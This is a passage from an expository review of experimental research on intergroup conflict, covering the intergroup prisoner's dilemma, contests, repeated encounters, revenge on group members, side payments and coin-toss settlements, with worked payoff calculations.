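The students who harmed rivals in one version also tended to withhold help in the other, with correlations of 0.48 and 0.72 depending on which version came first. This supports Weisel and Böhm's view that the two choices express the same motive.

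Students who had already played the helping version put significantly fewer tokens into the harmful pool than students who started with the harming version. Playing the harming version first made no difference to how much help students withheld. Order also changed the effect of loyalty. Students rated their commitment to their group on a seven-point scale, and when the harming version came first, each extra point went with 0.43 more tokens in the harmful pool. When it came second, the figure was 0.08, which is indistinguishable from zero.

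Weisel concludes that potential rivals should meet first in a setting where they can help each other. That may be good advice, but his own explanation of the result gives it only limited support. He suggests that a hostile student, who expresses her hostility in the helping version by choosing the own-group pool, may simply choose the same pool again in the harming version, where it happens to be harmless. If so, the first game gave her a habit without improving her view of the rivals, and the effect might disappear in a conflict where the options look different. The experiment also can't show how long the effect lasts, because students made both decisions in a single session.

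### Seeing the conflict as group against group

The low rate of harm in the early experiments also depended on how the instructions described the conflict. Weisel and Zultan (2021) kept the payoffs the same but described the conflict as either between individuals or between groups. When it was described as between individuals, players mostly helped their own group without harming the other, as in earlier research. When it was described as between groups, they harmed the other group more and gave less to the own-group pool, and hostility became about as important a motive as loyalty.

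Players in Weisel and Zultan's group frame did more harm than players in any earlier IPD-MD experiment, all of which had used the individual frame. Discussion within the group still increased harmless contributions under both frames. It also increased harm under the group frame, though this effect was only marginally significant. People in real conflicts usually think in terms of groups, so the four-fifths reduction from 2008 is probably close to the best case.

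People's expectations of the other side also matter. Columbus, Thielmann and colleagues (2023), in *Parochial reciprocity*, had 973 supporters of the US Democratic Party play the IPD-MD against Republicans. Republicans who used the harmful pool took money from the Democrats in one condition, but their choice had no effect on the Democrats in the other. Democrats who cared more about their own group were no more likely to harm the Republicans. Democrats who expected the Republicans to harm them were more likely to harm the Republicans, but only in the condition where the Republicans could take their money.

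These players could not protect themselves by harming their rivals, because everyone decided only once and at the same time. Columbus and colleagues describe the behaviour as retaliation in advance. They measured expectations but did not vary them, so some Democrats may have assumed that Republicans shared their own hostility. But that assumption alone would have produced the same link between expectation and harm even when the Republicans could do no damage.

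A pool that helps only one's own group is therefore likely to work better if each group can also see that the other is using its own pool. Columbus and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which aggression fell drastically when the other group could no longer do harm.

Recent work on groups in real conflicts also treats loyalty and hostility as separate. In *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict*, Böhm, Glowacki and colleagues developed measures of both in five studies with 1,121 participants. The Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law reports in *How Parochialism and Altruism Shape Our Conflict Behavior* that people who have experienced violence or threats are more willing to help their own group, while the tendency to disadvantage others depends mainly on how intense people think the conflict is. This tendency to disadvantage others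 can differ from one outgroup to another, as it did among the German students.

### When there is only one prize

Much of the aggression that researchers measure in the ordinary IPD thus comes from players who want to help their own group and have no other way to do it. But the IPD-MD is unusually favourable to peace, because a token in the own-group pool helps teammates exactly as much as a token in the pool that also harms the rivals, so players can spare the rivals without helping their own group any less.

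Groups that compete for a single prize can't help their own side win without harming the other, because only one can win. An architects' office that spends its evenings training staff instead of working on a tender harms nobody, but it won't win the commission that way.

The contest model shows how much a harmless alternative could still achieve. Suppose the contest described at the start, with two groups of four and a prize of v = 1,000 tokens per winning member, also gives each group a fund. The fund pays every member of the group m tokens for each token that anyone in the group puts in, where m is below 1. A selfish member never uses the fund, because she gets back only m tokens for each token she contributes. If she doesn't buy a ticket, she still does best by keeping the money, so two selfish groups spend v/4 = 250 tokens each, as before.

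Members who maximise their group's joint earnings would use the fund. A ticket now costs the group the 4m tokens that the fund would have paid out, instead of 1. As long as they have tokens to spare, they stop buying tickets when

4v · X_B/(X_A + X_B)² = 4m,

which gives X = v/(4m) for each group when both sides spend the same. The fund reduces spending only if m is above 0.25, because otherwise the group does at least as well by letting members keep their tokens. With m = 0.5, so that each token brings the group 2, spending falls from 1,000 tokens to 500.

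A harmless outlet therefore reduces contest spending that comes from loyalty, but not selfish spending. It would also do little about overspending that comes from errors or the pleasure of winning. These causes may matter a lot, since Chowdhury, Mukherjee and Sheremeta's participants spent just as much when their teammates and rivals were only recordings.

The fund also cannot bring peace by itself, because if neither group is buying tickets, one token spent on the first ticket would earn a group's four members 2,000 tokens in total, while the same token in the fund would earn them 2.

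## Do repeated encounters lead to restraint or to revenge?

A group that can win the whole prize with one ticket has little reason to hold back if it will never meet its rivals again. If the groups will meet again, the rivals can retaliate, and the damage may outweigh the prize. Economists call the effect of later meetings on present choices the shadow of the future. It can also increase fighting, because retaliation is itself fighting and can provoke more.

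### How likely must another meeting be?

If each group acts as one player, the intergroup prisoner's dilemma (IPD) becomes a two-player prisoner's dilemma. In the earlier example with two groups of three, each member gains 1 if her whole group contributes and the other group contributes nothing. If both groups contribute everything, everyone ends up 2 worse off than in peace.

Suppose that each group holds back until the other attacks and then fights in every later round. An attack brings each attacker 1 immediately and costs her 2 in every later round. If the probability of another round is always p, she can expect p/(1 − p) more rounds. Attacking doesn't pay if

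2 · p/(1 − p) ≥ 1,

which means that p must be at least 1/3. In general, if an attack gains g once and loses l in each later round, the threat of retaliation can sustain peace when p ≥ g/(g + l). If the temptation doubled from 1 to 2, the chance of another round would have to be at least 1/2.

Repetition makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it. Fighting in every round is also an equilibrium, however long the game lasts, because a group that holds back alone loses 3 instead of 2. If the groups know which round is last, they both attack in it because nobody can retaliate afterward. That leaves them no reason to hold back in the round before, and so on back to the first round. Many experimenters therefore end the game at random or keep the number of rounds secret.

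Pairs of individuals behave roughly as this theory predicts. In Dal Bó's *Cooperation under the shadow of the future*, players of a prisoner's dilemma cooperated more when another round was more likely.

Groups also face a free-rider problem. Retaliation costs the member who carries it out, so a selfish member leaves it to her teammates. If they all do the same, a rival group whose members act together can attack without facing retaliation.

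Groups also have trouble knowing whom to blame. A single contribution from the other side may be a mistake, the act of one aggressive member or the start of an attack. Suppose each person strays from a truce in one round out of twenty. Between two individuals, somebody strays in about 10 percent of rounds, but between two groups of three, somebody strays in about 26 percent. If any contribution triggers full retaliation, the truce between the groups would last about four rounds on average.

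### Less fighting without a truce

Fighting between groups declines in repeated games even without communication. *Experimental study of repeated team-games* (Bornstein, Winter and Goren, 1996) compared 40 rounds of the intergroup prisoner's dilemma (IPD) with a prisoner's dilemma that had the same structure but only one group. Players initially contributed more when they faced a rival group, but contributions fell until the difference disappeared. Simulations of players who learned from their past earnings supported the explanation that participants were gradually learning how the game worked.

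Players learned that contributing didn't pay them personally. A low contribution rate can therefore come from free-riding and doesn't show that the groups have made peace. In *The Effect of Repeated Play in the IPG and IPD Team Games*, Bornstein, Erev and Goren (1994) found little support for the idea that players cooperated in response to what others had done earlier.

This decline in fighting saves the players money, but it depends on each group failing to mobilise its members. It would be smaller in a contest, where even purely selfish groups spend v/4 each.

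### Groups that can plan together

Goren and Bornstein, in *The Effects of Intragroup Communication on Intergroup Cooperation*, tested what happens when groups can mobilise. They had 120 students at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem play 60 rounds of the IPD in groups of three, without telling them how many rounds there would be. In half of the 20 sessions, teammates talked before every round, at first for six minutes and later for one. The two groups in a session could never talk to each other.

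Players contributed 25 percent of the time without talk and 63 percent of the time with it. Contributions fell over time in both versions, but outcomes varied widely among the talking groups. The table sorts their ten sessions by what the players earned in the last 30 rounds, on a scale where 0 percent represents earnings if everybody always contributed and 100 percent represents earnings if nobody did.

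| Outcome | Sessions | Earnings on this scale | Contributions after a round in which the rivals contributed nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peace | 4 | 85–100% | 4% |
| In between | 3 | 26–32% | 82% |
| Full conflict | 3 | 0–11% | 87% |

In the peaceful sessions, the contribution rate was 4 percent after a round without any attack and 86 percent after a round in which even one rival had contributed. Goren and Bornstein call this strategy all-or-none tit-for-tat (tit-for-tat means copying the other side's last move). Part of the difference may arise because these sessions had a violent phase followed by a peaceful one. But in the other sessions, groups mostly kept attacking rivals who had just held back.

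Groups reached peace by making their peaceful intentions obvious. In the peaceful sessions, one group went from three contributors to none in a single round, and often stayed at none for at least another round. Smaller reductions were much less effective. In one session, a group cut its contributors from three to one and its rivals did the same, but the partial truce eventually collapsed into full conflict.

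Goren and Bornstein suggest that a small reduction looks to the rival group like a breakdown of discipline rather than an offer of peace. A group that thinks its rivals are losing discipline does best to attack, because the rivals may be unable to retaliate. Nobody in the peaceful sessions expressed mistrust of a teammate, which fits this explanation.

Stopping completely is a risk, but it can be worth taking even if the rivals probably won't follow. With the payoffs used above, a group that stops alone loses an extra 1 per member in each round, while mutual peace saves each member 2 per round. Suppose a group stops for two rounds to see whether the rivals follow, and goes back to fighting if they don't. If the chance of another round is 75 percent, stopping raises the group's expected earnings when the chance that the rivals follow is above about 26 percent.

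Competitive remarks about the other group were about as common in peaceful sessions as in violent ones. But players in the peaceful sessions more often said that zero contributions would be best for both groups, and more often assumed that their rivals had realised this too. Goren and Bornstein did not assign groups to think this way, so the remarks may partly reflect how the rivals were already behaving. The comparison still suggests that groups can reach peace without liking each other.

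Talking within groups was nevertheless harmful on average. It made complete peace possible in some sessions but led to near-total conflict in others.

Free-riding disappears when a group makes a single joint decision, and such groups may handle repeated encounters better than individuals do. In *Using Team Discussions to Understand Behavior in Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner’s Dilemma Games*, Cooper and Kagel (2022) found that teams of two learned to cooperate faster than individuals and sustained cooperation more stably. Each team could also see exactly what its opponent had done, which removed much of the difficulty of assigning blame.

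### Expecting to meet again

Psychologists have often found that groups compete more than individuals do in games with the same payoffs. *Long-term outcome maximization and the reduction of interindividual-intergroup discontinuity* (Insko, Schopler and colleagues, 1998) found that this difference shrank when participants' opponents secretly worked for the experimenters and played tit-for-tat.

Insko and his co-authors later tested whether merely expecting future meetings would help. In *Interindividual–intergroup discontinuity reduction through the anticipation of future interaction* (2001), they reported that the expectation made groups less competitive but had no such effect on individuals. Perhaps individuals were already so much less competitive that they had little room to improve.

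The effect on groups appeared only when their members both scored high on a personality measure of abstract thinking and trusted their opponents. This result needs replication because it depends on two traits, but it fits what happened in Jerusalem. A distant future can restrain a group only if its members think through the consequences of an attack and believe the other side would respond to restraint.

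### When a longer future makes fighting pay

In the experiments described so far, fighting left both sides as strong as before. In many real conflicts, the winner gains territory, resources or control, and the loser may never be able to fight back. McBride and Skaperdas (2014) showed in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future* that when winning brings this kind of lasting advantage, a longer future makes fighting more attractive.

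In one experiment, 72 participants at the University of California, Los Angeles, played in pairs for a prize of 100 points per round. If both chose to split the prize, each received 50 points but paid 30 for arms, leaving 20 in that round and in every later one. If either chose to fight, 30 points of the first round's prize were destroyed, and the computer picked the winner at random. The winner took the other 70 points, and both players still paid 30 for arms. From the second round on, the winner received the full 100 points without paying for arms, and the loser received nothing.

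In the first round, fighting therefore leaves each player with 5 points on average instead of 20, a loss of 15. In every later round, the players average 50 points instead of 20, because they no longer spend anything on arms. Fighting pays if

30 · p/(1 − p) > 15,

which means that p must be above 1/3. This is the same threshold as in the IPD example, but there a higher chance of meeting again supports peace and here it supports war.

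| Chance of another round | Average total if both split | Average total if either fights | Choices to fight | Pairs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5 | 27% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 55 | 63% | 13% |
| 0.75 | 80 | 155 | 66% | 8% |

Participants chose to fight more than twice as often when there might be another round as when there would not be one. They fought about equally often whether the chance of another round was 50% or 75%, although the average advantage of fighting was 15 points in the first case and 75 in the second. Some may have split the prize because they disliked the risk of ending up with nothing.

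When there was no second round and fighting made no financial sense, participants chose peace 73 percent of the time. Almost half of the pairs still failed to settle, because either player could start a fight. Groups could find it even harder to settle than these individuals did. If any of six people could start a fight and each chose peace 73 percent of the time, only about 15 percent of conflicts would end in a settlement.

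The settlement in this game is an armed peace, in which the two players together spend 60 of their 100 points on arms every round. When enough rounds lie ahead, one destructive fight therefore wastes less than a permanent stand-off. Mutual disarmament would be much better, giving each player 50 points per round without a fight, but the game doesn't allow it. McBride and Skaperdas assume that the two sides can't make enforceable agreements about arms, and argue that such agreements may require independent courts and similar institutions.

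The result also depends on the loser being out of the game for good. Suppose a defeated player has a chance r of recovering before each later round, after which both players go back to splitting the prize and paying for arms. The winner's advantage then lasts only until the game ends or the loser recovers, so fighting is more profitable than settling only if p · (1 − r) is above 1/3, where p is the chance of another round. If p is 75 percent, settling is more profitable once r exceeds about 56 percent. Helping losers recover quickly, or limiting what winners can take, would therefore remove the incentive to fight.

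In McBride and Skaperdas's game, a fight destroys the same amount no matter how heavily armed the sides are. *The Costs of Conflict* argues that cooperation is more likely under the more realistic assumption that destruction depends on how many arms the two sides have.

### Revenge on people who did nothing

A threat deters attackers only if they expect retaliation. But people may also retaliate when doing so no longer deters anyone, and they may target someone who had nothing to do with the attack. *Reciprocity towards groups* (Hugh-Jones and Leroch, 2012) tested whether people take revenge on other members of an offender's group.

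The experiment had 240 participants, recruited at the University of Hamburg, in 15 sessions of 16 people. In each session, the computer randomly sorted people into four groups with different colours, and teammates answered quiz questions together over an online chat. One group then received a bonus. In three sessions, the bonus went to the group with the best score, and in the other twelve to a group the computer picked at random.

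Participants then played a series of games in pairs. Two players put 50 tokens each into a common fund, and each could take up to 50 back. The experimenters multiplied whatever was left by 1.5 and shared it equally. Taking a token earned a player 0.25 tokens more than leaving it, but reduced her partner's earnings by 0.75. After learning what her first partner had taken, each player played again with someone else. This second partner sometimes came from the first partner's group and sometimes from a different one.

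When the bonus was random, players took 0.22 more tokens from an unconnected second partner for each token their first partner had taken. They took 0.45 more if the second partner belonged to the first partner's group. Hugh-Jones and Leroch call the difference, 0.23 tokens, group reciprocity. In the sessions where the winners of the quiz received the bonus, the difference was −0.11, which is indistinguishable from zero. There were only three such sessions, so this estimate is imprecise.

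People treated an offender's teammates worse, but they also treated a generous person's teammates better. According to the regression estimates for the random-bonus sessions, if the first partner took nothing, players took about 5 tokens less from that partner's teammate than from an unconnected person. If the first partner took all 50 tokens, players took about 6 more from the teammate. The average first-round take across all sessions was 28 tokens, and at that level players took only about 1 extra token from the teammate. Group reciprocity therefore did little extra damage on average, but it would do much more in a setting where most people behave badly.

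Players who considered the quiz unfair showed about three and a half times as much group reciprocity as those who considered it fair. This and the difference between the two kinds of bonus suggest that a sense of unfair advantage makes people hold a whole group responsible. The results don't show that groups must be equally rich, because the bonus was just as large when the best team won it. Every session had a bonus, so the experiment didn't test how people behave when no group has an advantage. An organiser might prevent some revenge by allocating advantages by a rule that people accept.

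Players retaliated against the culprit's teammate even though they knew which partner had taken their tokens and that their new partner was someone else. But they could not retaliate against the culprit in the second round, so the experiment does not show whether they would have spared the teammate if they could have punished the culprit.

Some of the apparent revenge may have been caution, because a player who has met one greedy member of a group may expect the next to be greedy too. When Hugh-Jones and Leroch controlled for what players expected their second partner to take, group reciprocity fell by about half. But it persisted when a computer chose the second partner's action at random and players knew this, so expectations cannot explain all of it.

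People did not detectably retaliate for harm done to others. A five-minute quiz with members of other groups did not detectably reduce group reciprocity either, but the quiz was very short and the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a sizeable effect.

Taking tokens in revenge also earned the player money, whereas outgroup punishment, in the strict sense, requires the punisher to give something up. The results therefore show whom people choose to exploit, but not how much they would sacrifice for revenge.

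### Punishing one's own members

A group could prevent revenge against innocent people by punishing its own offenders. The political scientists James Fearon and David Laitin argued in 1996 that ethnic groups often keep the peace this way, with the victim's group ignoring the offence.

In the IPD, a small fine could be enough to stop a player from attacking. A player who values each teammate's earnings at 0.6 of her own, and doesn't care about the rivals, comes out only 0.2 ahead by contributing to an attack, so a fine slightly above 0.2 would deter her. But each of her teammates earns 1 from the attack, so they have a reason to fine her only if they fear retaliation. If all three rivals retaliate, each teammate loses 3 per round, so this kind of policing makes sense mainly when the groups will meet again.

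The power to punish does not by itself lead groups to restrain their own aggressive members. In Abbink and colleagues' contests, it more than tripled the losses. Punishment can promote peace only if members see that a teammate's attack brings retaliation on the whole group.

### What a past contest leaves behind

A history of conflict may make it harder for groups to work together, even after the conflict ends. *The Effect of Conflict History on Cooperation Within and Between Groups* (Beekman, Cheung and Levely, 2014) tested this with 300 participants in Prague. Most first played ten rounds of a contest between two groups of three, in which they spent about twice the equilibrium amount. They then played ten rounds of a nested public goods game, with a fund for each group and a joint fund for both.

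In this second game, each player had 100 tokens per round. Each token put into the own-group fund paid 0.5 tokens to each of the group's three members. Each token put into the joint fund paid all six players 0.33 tokens each (low return) or 0.5 tokens each (high return). Some groups played this game with their former rivals and others with a group they had not met. A control group played the game before any contest.

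| History and return on the joint fund | Kept | Own-group fund | Joint fund | Earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contest, low return | 59.2 | 7.7 | 33.2 | 137.0 |
| Contest with a different group, low return | 48.3 | 10.1 | 41.6 | 146.6 |
| Contest with the same group, low return | 46.4 | 15.0 | 38.6 | 146.1 |
| Contest with a different group, high return | 36.1 | 5.4 | 58.5 | 219.6 |
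| Contest with the same group, high return | 48.0 | 7.5 | 44.5 | 192.7 |

When the return was low, former rivals put about as much into the joint fund as groups that had fought a different opponent. They also put twice as much into their own-group fund as groups with no history of conflict, a statistically significant difference. So the contest strengthened cooperation within groups without clearly damaging cooperation between them.

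The damage from past rivalry was more visible when the joint fund paid a high return. Groups facing a new partner responded to the higher return by contributing 17 more tokens, while former rivals added only 6, which is not a statistically significant increase. At the high return, former rivals contributed 14 fewer tokens than groups with new partners and earned about 12 percent less. The evidence for this gap is borderline (p = 0.059 in a test that treats each pair of groups as one observation).

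Beekman and colleagues conclude that past conflict makes people care less about their former rivals, but the way players used the tokens they withheld suggests caution more than spite. At the high return, a token in either fund helped teammates equally, so a player could deny the rivals money at no cost by choosing the own-group fund. Former rivals withheld 14 more tokens than groups with new partners did, but they put only 2 of these in the own-group fund and kept the other 12 for themselves. They may have doubted that the other side would contribute, though Beekman and colleagues point out that the gap didn't shrink over the ten rounds, as it might have if players were learning what to expect.

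The experiment also had no high-return version without a contest, so it can't show whether former rivals cooperated less than groups that had never fought. Halevy, Weisel and Bornstein's 2012 experiment is more encouraging. Groups with a hostile past largely stopped harming each other once they had a harmless way to help their own side.

### What turns repetition towards peace

Whether repeated encounters lead to restraint depends first on what the winner of a fight gains. If victory brings a lasting advantage, groups have more reason to attack when they expect to keep interacting for longer. Better communication or greater confidence that the other side will retaliate won't remove that incentive, so limits on what the winner keeps have to come first.

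If two groups remain equally able to fight back, repeated encounters favour peace when each group can control its own members and show unmistakably that it has decided to stop fighting. In Goren and Bornstein's experiment, a group could only show this by not fighting, which risked another attack. If the groups could communicate with each other, as Leibbrandt and Sääksvuori's groups did to take turns winning, they could agree to stop in the same round, so neither would have to go first.

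However, a group disciplined enough to enforce a truce can also organise an attack. Where rivals have no credible way to signal peace, it may be safer to leave them disorganised, since the silent groups in Jerusalem did much less harm on average than the groups that could plan together.

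## Can rivals buy peace or agree to a coin toss?

A group that stops fighting to show that it wants a truce risks another attack. It could instead pay its rivals not to fight, which is called a side payment. The payment is binding if accepting it rules out the fight, and non-binding if the rivals can take the money and fight anyway. Two sides can also agree to let a coin toss decide who gets the prize, which saves them both the cost of the contest. Nearly all the evidence on these methods comes from contests between individuals rather than groups.

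### What a payment should achieve

Kimbrough and Sheremeta (2013), in *Side-Payments and the Costs of Conflict*, tested side payments in a two-stage game. First, one player (the proposer) offers money to the other (the responder). If the responder accepts a binding offer, she keeps the money, the proposer gets the prize and there is no conflict. If she rejects it, they compete for the prize in a lottery contest.

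Suppose the prize is 100 tokens. In equilibrium, each player spends a quarter of the prize, 25 tokens, on the contest and wins half the time, so fighting is worth 50 − 25 = 25 tokens to each of them. A responder who cares only about money should accept any binding offer above 25, so the proposer offers 26 and keeps 74. Peace saves the 50 tokens they would have spent on fighting, and nearly all of the saving goes to the proposer.

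A non-binding offer should have no effect on the contest. A responder who has taken the money can still earn another 25 tokens on average by fighting, so she will accept it and fight. A proposer who foresees this will offer nothing, and the contest will go ahead.

In the experiment, the prize was 60 tokens, so the fight was worth 15 tokens to each side and the predicted binding offer was about 15. The 104 participants were students at a private American university. They played 30 rounds, each against a randomly chosen opponent, so they had little chance to build trust.

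| | No payments | Binding payments | Non-binding payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average offer (predicted) | – | 26.2 (15) | 11.0 (0) |
| Pairs that fought | 100% | 32% | 86% |
| Spending per player in a fight | 29.3 | 26.5 | 24.0 |
| Proposer's earnings | 0.7 | 22.7 | 4.7 |
| Responder's earnings | 0.7 | 20.1 | 14.0 |
| Joint earnings (predicted) | 1.4 (30) | 42.8 (60) | 18.7 (30) |

Without payments, the players wasted almost the whole prize. Binding payments saved most of it, though less than predicted. Non-binding payments also helped, although in theory they should have made no difference.

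With binding payments, 87 percent of the gain in joint earnings came from avoided fights, and the rest came from lower spending in the fights that still happened. With non-binding payments, avoided fights accounted for only 39 percent of the gain. Kimbrough and Sheremeta valued each avoided fight at what other pairs in the same version spent on fighting. Using what players spent when payments were impossible would raise the shares to about 96 and 48 percent. An earlier draft, *Make him an offer he can't refuse* (2010), gave similar figures of 98 and 49 percent.

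### Why people turn down good offers

Responders rejected 32.5 percent of binding offers. The rejected offers averaged 23.3 tokens, but players who went on to fight earned only about 3.5 tokens on average.

One possible reason is that some people enjoy winning. Players who offered little as proposers tended to reject more offers as responders, so some of them may have preferred to fight.

Another possible reason is that responders found the offers unfair. The binding version resembles the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to divide a sum of money and both get nothing if the other refuses. People often reject small shares in that game. Here, the predicted offer would leave the proposer with three times as much as the responder, even though the computer had assigned their roles at random.

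Because responders rejected most low offers, a generous offer was also the most profitable. Responders accepted 17 percent of offers between 0 and 20 tokens, 69 percent of offers between 20 and 40, and all higher offers. At those rates, a proposer who offered the predicted 15 tokens would earn about 11 on average, while one who offered 27 would earn about 24. Proposers may therefore have offered nearly half the prize out of self-interest.

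### How a payment that binds nobody might calm a fight

Proposers made a positive offer in 68.5 percent of rounds even when offers were non-binding, meaning that responders could keep the money and still fight. Larger offers were more likely to bring peace. Responders stayed out of the fight 9 percent of the time when the offer was between 0 and 20 tokens, 33 percent when it was between 20 and 40, and 46 percent when it was higher. Some responders evidently treated accepting the money as a promise not to fight. In 43 cases, responders refused a positive offer. They may have felt that taking it would be dishonest or wanted to show that it was too small.

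The payment may also have reduced spending among those who still fought, because an offer signals that the proposer would rather not fight. When responders accepted a positive offer but fought anyway, they spent 22.9 tokens on average and proposers spent 24.9, compared with 28.6 and 26.8 when responders rejected the offer. There is no sign that responders used the money to fight harder. Proposers spent less when they had offered more, but perhaps only because they had a fixed budget for the round.

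Kimbrough and Sheremeta did not assign the offers at random, so peaceful people may have both offered more and spent less. The money can't explain all of the drop in spending, because responders who were offered nothing spent only about 24 or 25 tokens, compared with 29.3 in the version without payments. Perhaps having a stage for making peace leads people to think about what fighting costs. The difference in spending between these versions was only marginally significant (p = 0.071), although it accounts for more than half of the gain from non-binding payments.

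Those gains also went mostly to responders. Making a serious non-binding offer lost the proposer money on average, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose she offers s tokens, which the responder is sure to accept, and the responder then stays out of the fight with probability q. The proposer keeps the prize of 60 in peace and makes about 6 tokens from a fight, but loses s in both cases. The offer pays only if

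60q + 6(1 − q) − s > 6,

which means that q must be above s/54. An offer of 30 tokens would need to bring peace 56 percent of the time, but offers of about that size did so only 33 percent of the time. Theory was therefore right that selfish proposers should not make such offers, even though the two players together gained from them.

### When proposers have earned their position

A responder might be more willing to leave the prize alone if she thinks the proposer deserves it. Kimbrough and Sheremeta (2014), in *Why can't we be friends?*, tested this with non-binding payments and the same prize of 60 tokens. The computer assigned the roles at random in one version, while in the other, the half of participants who scored higher on a ten-question general knowledge quiz became proposers.

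Pairs avoided a fight in 23 percent of rounds when proposers had earned their role and in 16 percent when roles were random, mainly because proposers who had earned their role kept making offers. Proposers in both versions offered about 18 tokens on average in the first ten rounds. By the last ten rounds, the average had fallen to 7.0 tokens when roles were random but only to 16.0 when they were earned. Responders were also somewhat less likely to fight a proposer who had earned her role when offers were the same size, but the evidence for this is weak (p = 0.09).

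The extra peace did not significantly change the players' joint earnings, which averaged 18.4 tokens with earned roles and 20.3 with random ones. When roles were random, proposers spent less in a fight if the responder had accepted their offer than if she had refused it. Proposers who had earned their role spent just as much in both cases. Kimbrough and Sheremeta interpret this as retaliation by people who felt that the responder had taken their money and then disregarded their right to the prize, although they did not measure what players believed.

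People seem to resent an advantage less when its owner has earned it, as with the quiz bonus in Hugh-Jones and Leroch's experiment, but the owner may also get angrier when somebody challenges it. Clear entitlements are therefore likely to reduce harm only if both sides recognise them.

### Why a strong side refuses to toss a coin

Unlike a side payment, a fair coin toss doesn't require a prize worth money or somebody willing to pay first. People have used methods like this to settle real disputes, even over large sums. The auction houses Sotheby's and Christie's, for example, played rock-paper-scissors for a contract to sell art worth 17.8 million dollars.

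Kimbrough, Sheremeta and Shields (2014), in *Parity Promotes Peace*, studied when two rivals would agree to toss a coin. Both had to choose the coin, and its result was then binding. If either refused, they fought, and one player's spending counted for more than the other's. If each token the stronger player spends buys k lottery tickets and each token the weaker player spends buys one, the stronger player wins with probability

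k · e₁/(k · e₁ + e₂),

where e₁ and e₂ are the amounts that the stronger and the weaker player spend. In equilibrium, they spend the same amount, v · k/(k + 1)², so the stronger player wins with probability k/(k + 1). Subtracting her spending from the value of that chance leaves

v · k/(k + 1) − v · k/(k + 1)² = v · k²/(k + 1)².

A fair coin is worth v/2 to her. She therefore prefers it only if k²/(k + 1)² is below 1/2, which means that k must be below about 2.4. The weaker player always prefers the coin. With a prize of 100 tokens, the two levels of inequality in the experiment gave these predictions:

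| | Strengths 1.5 to 1 | Strengths 4 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending per player in a fight | 24 | 16 |
| Stronger player's chance of winning | 60% | 80% |
| Value of a fight to the stronger player | 36 | 64 |
| Value of a fight to the weaker player | 16 | 4 |
| Value of the coin toss to each | 50 | 50 |

The stronger player has more reason to agree to a coin toss when the rivals are almost equally strong. She gives up only a small advantage in her chance of winning, and she avoids a more expensive fight, because evenly matched rivals spend more. With strengths of 4 to 1, she would trade an 80 percent chance of winning for a 50 percent chance and save only 16 tokens.

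The experiment had 180 participants, who kept the same opponent for 15 rounds. As predicted, the option of a coin toss reduced conflict significantly more when the players were close in strength, but some of these players fought anyway. Very unequal players often avoided a fight, although theory predicted that the stronger one would always refuse the coin toss.

Overspending could explain why strong players sometimes agreed to a coin toss. If both players spend twice the equilibrium amount, which is common in these contests, the stronger one still wins 80 percent of the time but pays 32 tokens instead of 16. A fight is then worth 48 tokens to her, slightly less than the coin toss. Strong players may also have valued fairness, or wanted to avoid a quarrel with someone they would face again in the next round.

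A strong side that refuses a fair coin might accept a biased one. With strengths of 4 to 1, any coin that gives the stronger player between a 64 and 96 percent chance of winning is better for both players than the predicted fight. A binding side payment could also work, since in theory the weaker player would give up her claim for a little over 4 tokens. Both settlements reflect the balance of power, so the two sides first have to agree on what it is, while a fair coin only requires them to agree that they are roughly equal.

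### Keeping an agreement that nobody enforces

The loser of a coin toss gets nothing, so she has good reason to fight if the result isn't binding. *Commitment problems in conflict resolution* (Kimbrough, Rubin and colleagues, 2015) reports that people often keep to a non-binding result anyway. They were more likely to keep to it if they had chosen to take part, but only when taking part cost them something.

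For two equal rivals and a prize of 100 tokens, a coin toss is worth 50 tokens to each if both honour it. If the loser always fights, it is worth 25, the same as having no toss. Players who plan to fight if they lose, and expect their rival to do the same, therefore lose nothing by joining a free toss, but they won't pay to join one. A fee might matter because it keeps these players out.

But a fee doesn't keep out a cheat who expects her rival to be honest. She takes the prize without a fight if she wins the coin toss, and starts a fight worth 25 tokens to her if she loses. That gives her 62.5 tokens on average, more than an honest player can expect. She would therefore pay a higher fee than an honest player would, so willingness to pay is better evidence that a player trusts her rival than that she is trustworthy.

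Charging for the procedure is also a poor way to reduce conflict overall. Kimbrough and colleagues found more conflict when people had to pay to take part than when taking part was free or compulsory. Those who paid were more likely to keep an agreement, but that didn't make up for the conflicts elsewhere.

In an experiment on alliances by Ke, Konrad and Morath (2015), allies who had beaten a common enemy could either share the winnings peacefully or fight each other over them. Letting them declare beforehand, at no cost, that they would not attack each other did not make a peaceful settlement more likely. Allies fought more often when the peaceful shares were unequal, which fits the responders' dislike of low offers.

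### Do groups choose a settlement?

*Do groups fight more?* (Ke, Morath and Seelos, 2023) compared how often individuals and pairs choose to fight when they could take a safe payment instead. In each of 24 rounds, 368 students at Wuhan University each chose between a contest and a sure payment of 52 tokens. In equilibrium, the contest was worth 50 tokens to each player, whether she fought alone or with a partner, so everyone should have taken the sure payment.

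If partners in a pair chose differently, a coin toss determined the pair's choice. If the two sides then chose differently, another coin toss determined whether they fought. In a contest, partners had up to a minute to chat about how much to spend. They shared the costs and the prize equally, so neither could free-ride on the other, which removed an important difference between groups and individuals.

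| Who faced whom | Choices to fight |
|---|---|
| One player against another | 55% |
| Two pairs, with new partners every round | 56% |
| Two pairs, with partners who could stay together | 63% |
| A pair against a single player | 71% |
| A single player against a pair | 42% |

Being in a group did not by itself make people choose to fight more often. In the second half of the experiment, players with changing partners chose to fight slightly less often than single players, if anything. The difference came from players whose earlier chats had been long. Ke and colleagues suggest that these players avoided the contest because they expected trouble agreeing on a joint amount. Internal disagreement may not always favour peace, however, because real groups have to agree on whether to settle and on what terms. In the experiment, a coin decided for the partners whether to settle.

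Partners who had chosen to stay together fought more often than those who had just met. Some of this difference arose because people who wanted to fight were more likely to keep their partner, especially if the partner wanted to fight too. Ke and colleagues propose breaking up long-standing groups, but the experiment cannot show how much that would reduce conflict because it didn't randomly assign pairs to stay together.

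Pairs were most eager to fight when they faced a single player. They expected to win more often, and their opponents expected to win less often, although each side won about half the time. These mistaken beliefs explained only part of the difference. A single player who faces a group may be willing to accept a small settlement, while the group overestimates what it would gain by refusing to settle.

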